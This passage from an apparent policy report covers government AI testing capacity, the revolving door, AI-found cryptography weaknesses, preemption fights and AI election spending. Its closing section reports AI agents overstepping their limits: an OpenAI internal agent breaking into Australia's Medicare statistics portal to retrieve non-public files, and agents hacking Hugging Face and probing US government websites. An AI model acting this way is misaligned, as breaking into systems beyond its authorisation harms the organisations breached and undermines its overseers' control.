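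Neither the British nor the American government can match what developers pay. Many of the British institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". At the institute's top salary of $195,000, CAISI's $10 million would cover about 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

Computing power matters because a test can miss an ability that appears only when the model gets more time or more attempts. The institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate the risk of cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). CAISI's allocation for the year would last about six hours at the rate Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one,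 but a team with so little money has to skip many tests.

Both offices depend on the developers' consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with the major developers as voluntary. The British institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. Relying on consent has worked fairly well so far. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. But a developer can decide which model to share, for how long and with how much explanation, and it could stop sharing if the results became embarrassing.

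CAISI has had political trouble too. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and NIST's head has been acting director since. In June, a Republican senator asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), and by November it had stopped publishing them.

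The White House also planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials into its offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the administration could soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Outsiders cannot tell who is right as long as the center publishes nothing.

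### What the June order and the Super Intelligence Force added

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to volunteer new models for government review up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), this was the administration's first direct involvement in pre-release testing. The NSA runs classified benchmarks under the order. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good.

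Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the review period fell from 90 days to 30 before he signed. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, because the policy shifted in the industry's favor after its leaders intervened. But nobody has shown that the calls caused the change, or that the public needed the longer review.

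A short deadline may make a review less reliable. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that medicines the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Agency staff disputed the data. AI reviews also differ from drug reviews because a developer can release its model before officials have finished.

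That freedom is smaller than it looks, given the Commerce Department's warning to developers who ignore the order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), by an Axios journalist, reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them. If the report is right, the government has been controlling releases without the public knowing, and Fable 5 was only the most visible case.

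VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. That undersells CAISI, which had tested models for years and which Davis Wright Tremaine credited in June with a "significant concentration of technical expertise." Still, the NSA has far more people and money.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super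 Intelligence Force*, 2026). The force made senior officials more clearly responsible for AI, and Clayton, who oversees the NSA, has access to its expertise. There is no sign yet that the force added testers or any legal right to examine models.

### People who have worked for both sides

The people best able to test frontier models have often built them. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and later Google DeepMind before joining the institute. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the office that is now CAISI.

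Some officials have gone from government to the AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he stepped down as head of the NSA. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give his fees to charity. He later told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

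These moves could bias officials in two ways. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it, especially when the job pays many times a government salary. Someone who spent years at a developer may share its assumptions about which risks are serious and which rules are unworkable, even if they want nothing from it. Owning shares in a developer makes the conflict worse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion in May 2026, so he gave up a great deal of money to remove the conflict.

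The main argument for letting governments hire former industry staff is that training their own specialists would take too long. Those specialists would start with no experience of building frontier models, and the technology would have changed by the time they were ready. A rule against hiring former industry staff would also leave officials relying on the companies' explanations, which is also a source of bias.

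Research on other industries supports both views:

- **Patents:** Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality.
- **Securities:** deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 government lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases. Their results mostly fit the idea that lawyers enforce the law harder to show future employers how good they are, although they found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.
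- **Finance:** Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky soon after hiring former regulators. That suggests the firms wanted expertise, at least in part.

The prospect of an industry job may affect officials differently depending on their work. It could make lawyers and red-teamers work harder, because a lawyer impresses a future employer by winning cases and a red-teamer by breaking a model's safeguards. A patent examiner decides what a particular firm gets, and so could be lenient with a firm they hope to join. Officials who decide whether a model may be released, or how strict a rule should be, are in a similar position and are probably the greater worry. It would therefore make sense to let testers join developers fairly freely, but to require a longer gap before officials with that sort of power do so. Both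 groups should have to sell their shares in AI developers.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, messages and payments that seemed secure may not be. Future quantum computers could also break many current systems, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

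In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

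The government had known for some time. VandeHei reports that private talks began in the summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), eight large technology companies supported the call, but other messages that week confused even security experts. One cause was that Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on the new standards two days earlier.

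Britain helped clear this up. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, said on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He said he had learned of it from the American side through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The News International reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment (*Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

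The NSA had meanwhile asked the companies to pause their research on breaking encryption. The joint statement describes tighter security, limits on who can see the findings, and stronger safeguards to keep models from helping with new attacks, but it doesn't mention a pause. However, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two people who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused at the agency's request. One said Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei, writing at about the same time, was not sure that every company had complied.

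### Discovering, verifying and compelling

The known discoveries came from the companies. The NSA could have made the same discoveries without saying so, because codebreakers have good reason to keep them secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, years before academics did, and kept it secret until 1997. But VandeHei writes that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA, which would be odd if the agency had already made the same progress. The public evidence does not show that governments could discover these weaknesses themselves.

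Governments did show that they could verify the companies' claims. Whitehouse was very clear about this, although he did not explain how much of the checking Britain had done and how much the NSA had done. His center is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it has mathematicians who could check such a claim.

But this case was easy to check. The companies handed over a specific result, and experts can usually check a mathematical shortcut much faster than they can find one. A developer's assurance that a model is safe is harder to check, because the tester has to look for dangerous behavior without knowing where it might be. Governments also could not tell from the disclosures whether the companies had found anything else. It is unclear, too, how the NSA would know if a company secretly continued the research it had agreed to stop.

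The evidence on compulsion is mixed. If Reuters' sources are right, three of the most powerful AI companies stopped valuable work because an agency asked them to. They seem to have had doubts about the request. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and one of the sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months. Compliance is better evidence of state power when a company thinks the request unwise than when it agrees with it. Sam Altman of OpenAI did agree publicly, saying that the government was right to make decisions about codebreaking research.

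But no known law or order required the pause, so it showed the government's strong influence rather than legal compulsion. After June the companies knew that Commerce could take their products off the market. They also had their own reason to be careful, since a stolen attack on encryption would be a disaster for them too. No one knows yet what would happen if one of them refused.

The NSA is considering firmer controls: a rule that it see any significant findings first, limits on what paying customers can do with AI in cryptography, and security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements. The US government tried to control many advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and eventually failed. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, expects new controls to fail too, because foreign companies can do the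 research that American ones are barred from doing. Washington might well be able to restrict its own companies without keeping the knowledge from spreading.

Other governments had much less power. Britain received a classified briefing because of its intelligence partnership with the United States, but still left questions about the discovery's origin to the NSA. Foreign cryptographers at American companies might lose access to their own work if the NSA classifies it.

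### What would help governments check

The most direct remedy is a legal right to examine models, including unreleased ones, and to see how developers train them. Governments already have comparable rights in other industries. American bank examiners can demand records, and car safety officials can crash-test cars without the manufacturer's permission.

Such rights help only if officials act on what they find. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had seen serious problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. An AI regulator with full access could fail in the same way, particularly if its government wanted the models released quickly. A House committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Putting CAISI into law would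 make it harder for an administration to close or neglect the center, but would not by itself require developers to hand over anything.

Higher pay would probably help too. The British institute attracts capable people with salaries well below the industry's, and its record is better than CAISI's. But it also has about eight times the money and steadier political support, so it is hard to tell how much pay contributes. Some of its staff took large pay cuts because they believed in the work, and a government can't count on finding many more like them. Paying 100 specialists $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 6 percent of what the US government spent on nondefense AI research in 2025. The main obstacle is therefore political, since few legislators want to defend paying an official several times the president's salary.

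Public computing power is a less certain remedy. ARI, an advocacy group, says Congress provided $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computers and data. The National Science Foundation opened a center in September to expand that access (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). Britain has Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. These programs may train independent experts whom governments could later hire. But they do not let anyone inspect a company's closed model, and nobody has yet shown that they improve oversight.

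Better evidence supports funding for testing, because the British institute found that tests run on small budgets can miss dangerous abilities. Developers could supply the computing, as Anthropic promised to do when it was trying to get Fable 5 back on sale. That would be quick, but a developer that disliked the results could then supply less. A compulsory fee on all frontier developers, which the testing office could spend as it saw fit, would avoid that problem. The administration's 2027 budget request would instead cut funding for the laboratories of NIST, CAISI's parent body, from about $844 million to $729 million.

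## Company money and the fight over American AI law

Congress has not passed any law regulating frontier AI developers, including one giving federal testers a right to examine their models, so most of the binding American rules come from the states. Many AI companies and investors want federal law to override state laws, which is called preemption. President Trump supports them, but Congress had not passed preemption by December 2026. AI groups on both sides of the question spent $79 million on that year's congressional elections.

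### What California and New York passed

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it too broad and a threat to innovation. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, so the law doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its plan.

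New York's RAISE Act was weakened more. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | As the legislature passed it | As agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train models | Those with over $500 million in revenue |
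| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State office for AI oversight | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The ban on dangerous releases mattered most because nearly everything else in the act only requires developers to disclose information. Without the ban, both state laws let developers decide whether to release a model.

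The changes to the RAISE Act meet part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, because technology companies lobbied against the bill and the final version moved toward their position. But Hochul had a plausible public reason for the changes, which was to bring New York's rules close to California's, and she added an oversight office that the legislature's version lacked. Only evidence from the negotiations could show that she would have signed the stronger version if the companies had not lobbied.

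### The attempts to override state laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy attributes the vote to people wanting AI but also protection from abuse.

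The margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after his attempted compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

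| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the defense bill | Left out |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework for a national law | No statute |
| June 2026 | House draft with three years of preemption | A narrower bill followed in July |
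| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Sponsors rewriting it in November |

After losing in Congress, the administration tried to act alone. The December order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers Alan Butler's campaign against these measures. Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order cannot do so by itself, because state law gives way only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and rules that agencies make under authority from Congress.

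In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, tried to establish a conflict between federal law and state laws like Colorado's AI Act. It proposed a policy statement under which such a state law would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts recognize implied preemption, but they decide whether a conflict exists here, and by late November none had ruled on the commission's theory.

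The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On May 14, 2026, before a court had decided either suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once. As with OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6, a legal threat may have worked even though nobody had established that it was legally sound.

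### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act is about to take effect. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. In June the two published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would set national requirements for risk management, independent audits and incident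 reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

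On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require reports within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days. A ceiling would rule out both. A floor can be hard to apply, because a state law might require faster reports but exempt more companies, and someone would have to decide whether it was more protective.

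Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes broad preemption less likely. Trump can veto a bill he finds too strict, so Congress may well pass nothing. In the comparison with the East India Company, AI lobbyists had the easier task because they usually needed only to block a bill. To get preemption, however, they need Congress to pass one, because the state laws stay in force if it does nothing.

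### Lobbying and other channels of influence

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. The last federal disclosure filings for 2026 are due in January 2027. These totals are a poor guide to spending on AI policy because they cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes privacy and children's safety. They also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed most of the AI laws.

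Lobbying is only one way to influence policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy (which includes lobbying), ten named influence over academic research, and nine named information management. The experts worried mainly about capture that would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

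The study records what well-placed people believed in 2024, before the AI super PACs existed. It counts how many of them raised each channel, which may differ from how much each channel matters. Still, agenda-setting deserves attention because it can't be seen in votes. The June 2026 draft may be an example. In it, a Democrat and a Republican proposed suspending state laws for three years, less than a year after the Senate had rejected a moratorium almost unanimously. The proposal could reflect the companies' success in making a "patchwork" of state laws seem like the main problem. It could also be an ordinary compromise in which Democrats accepted some preemption to get federal safety rules.

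### The two camps of election money

A super PAC is a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, and it spends through separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. These figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

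Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and again in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence an election, although Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first as support for candidates who favor regulation. The restriction makes less difference than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's public education, the nonprofit has more of its other donors' money available for campaigns.

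News reports often exaggerate by treating Public First as Anthropic's own operation. The nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With the July gift, Anthropic's share is at most 40 percent. Some of the rest is also linked to the company, including $1 million that Amodei himself gave to the network.

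These sums are small for the industry. The $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on congressional races is less than Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for two days of computing power. Developers could spend far more if they thought it would work.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two networks' biggest fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other counts differ, probably because they include different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the safety groups' spending at $19 million, while *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million.

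Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you" and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

If Leading the Future wanted to keep an advocate of regulation out of Congress, it failed. It may not have caused Bores's defeat either, since Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who says the attacks helped Bores by provoking a backlash. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, and its candidate lost.

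Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will attack anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to defend them. A group could send its message even if its side lost the election. But Bores's defeat did not deter Trahan and Obernolte, who introduced their bill a month later.

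### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly into safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

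The following results come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Candidate helped | Network and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data-center group, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
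| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

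Public First overstated the results when it called the elections a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won control of Congress, and the Republicans whom either network had supported mostly lost along with other Republicans. In the Florida race, the only one in the table where the two networks took opposite sides, Public First spent three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost to a sitting congressman.

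The South Carolina race suggests that AI money can also hurt a candidate. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. She might have won anyway, but a candidate offered AI money in 2028 will have to consider how an opponent could use it against them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

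### Why a high win rate proves little

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, said it had supported the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to help candidates who lost.

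On White's figures, Fairshake won 84 of 92 races, or 91 percent. A group could expect to do almost as well even if its money changed nothing. If it supported 74 candidates who were certain to win and chose sides in the other 18 races by tossing a coin, it would expect to win 74 + 9 = 83 races, or 90 percent.

However, money given to favorites is not necessarily wasted. White suggests that it buys or rewards loyalty, and a grateful legislator in a safe seat may vote on AI for decades. That could explain Leading the Future's spending on safe seats. Any effect would appear in those members' votes from 2027 onward, not in the election results.

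### The crypto industry's campaign in 2024

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a crypto industry group that became famous during the 2024 elections. The industry spent about $130 million on those elections. Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who criticized crypto, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. The Argument concludes that the method worked and probably made many other candidates reluctant to propose rules for crypto.

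Brown and Bowman might have lost even without Fairshake's spending against them. Trump carried Brown's state by 11 points, and pro-Israel groups spent several times as much as Fairshake against Bowman. But the defeats may still have frightened politicians, because Fairshake took credit for Brown's and few politicians would study the details. In July 2025 many Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies tied to the dollar that the crypto industry had wanted, and Congress passed it. Fear of Fairshake could explain some of those Democratic votes, but so could Trump's enthusiasm for crypto or a belief that the industry needed clear rules.

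Brown ran again in 2026 and won, despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him. A threat like Fairshake's becomes less effective when a well-known target wins anyway.

AI companies had a harder task than crypto companies from the start. Crypto firms mostly wanted the same thing, few voters cared about the subject, and no wealthy group opposed them. Leading the Future faced a rival with comparable funds and a public that was turning against data centers. As early as March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries, mostly on candidates who lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

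### What would show that money changed a law

To show that spending changed election results, a researcher would need many close races and forecasts made before the money was spent. If the candidates a group supported did consistently better than the forecasts, and similar candidates without its help did not, the money probably mattered. Even then, the group might have known something the forecasters had missed. A single race like Bores's cannot settle the question, because too many other things affected the result.

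Showing that money changed a law is harder, because a group may give to legislators who already agree with it. It would be evidence of influence if legislators changed position after a donation or a threat while comparable colleagues who received neither did not. It would also be evidence if a company's wording appeared in a new draft of a bill soon after a meeting and nobody could give another reason for it. Testimony from staff would be stronger. The public record contains little evidence of these kinds for AI. The most plausible cases of pressure changing a law are the weakening of the RAISE Act and Colorado's rewrite of its AI law, and both happened before AI super PACs had decided any major election.

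A bill that a legislator quietly abandons leaves even less of a record. But at least some legislators keep their bills despite pressure to drop them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, then won his race for the state senate in June.

### Blocking rules or writing them

Critics of the AI industry have two nearly opposite fears. One is that companies will prevent regulation. Leading the Future's program fits this fear if preemption removes state laws and puts little in their place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. But defenders of preemption reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, because each set requires lawyers and paperwork whatever the company's size.

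The other fear is that large developers will welcome regulation and shape it to keep out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, makes this charge in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), saying that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and, eventually, a government power to slow or block dangerous releases. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against developers who use a model's answers to copy it. Those last two measures would handicap Chinese developers, whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's, so the company would profit from them even if its security arguments are entirely right.

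The state laws offer little support for this second fear so far. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers, so startups face few of these costs. A power to block releases would be harder to limit this way, because small companies can also build dangerous models. The cost of proving a model safe could keep some small companies out of the market, but exempting them would leave regulators unable to block any dangerous models they built.

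Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so its founders would oppose rules that favored established developers. But Brockman is president of OpenAI, an established developer, and he also donated to fight frontier regulation. His donation is hard to explain if such regulation mainly protects companies like his, unless he expects it to help Anthropic more than OpenAI.

### Public opinion and the split in the industry

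In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Yet when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. In Stigler's theory, an industry does best when its opponents do not care enough to pay attention, so a public that dislikes AI but votes on other issues offers only modest protection against capture.

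Data centers changed that in some places, since people can see them and worry about their own electricity bills. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which shows that the industry can lose badly when voters decide a question directly. But people who oppose a data center don't necessarily want audits of frontier models. A legislator could please angry voters by blocking construction and still give developers the safety rules they prefer.

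The split between the companies does more to limit capture on technical questions. The trucking rules Stigler studied had a rich sponsor and mostly unorganized opponents, while a legislator who wants to regulate frontier AI can now get expert advice and campaign support from Public First. Leading the Future's claim that a rule is unworkable is also less convincing when a frontier developer says it could comply.

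That protection applies only where the companies disagree. If all of them wanted more public money for data centers or less liability for accidents, neither network would fund the opposition. Groups without ties to developers are much smaller. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. If Anthropic stopped giving, Public First would have to replace up to two-fifths of its money.

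## The 2026 agent intrusions and the White House pact

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave money to opposite sides of the fight over American AI law, but on September 29, 2026, both signed a safety pact with President Trump. The pact followed several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organizations' computer systems. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Others had used American government websites in unauthorized ways.

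### How the governments found out

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on June 19, Canberra time, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

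OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs, a review it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models, in July. The security team had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. It sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws.

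According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

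The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the agency did not ask OpenAI for more details until September 22. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American capital markets, and data from the Census Bureau. The company said the agents obtained only public information (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The agencies agreed that no private data had leaked (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*).

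Accounts differ on who found the American activity. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI missed it and Transluce, an independent research lab, discovered it. But a Transluce spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lab had found new details about already known activity, so OpenAI probably deserves some credit. Transluce also found a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the lab lists further targets, including White House and Justice Department websites, but it found no case in which agents obtained non-public data. Some of this activity may have come from other companies' agents.

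| | Australia's Medicare portal | SEC and Commerce Department websites |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 19 | Summer 2026 |
| Who found it | OpenAI | OpenAI, with more details from Transluce |
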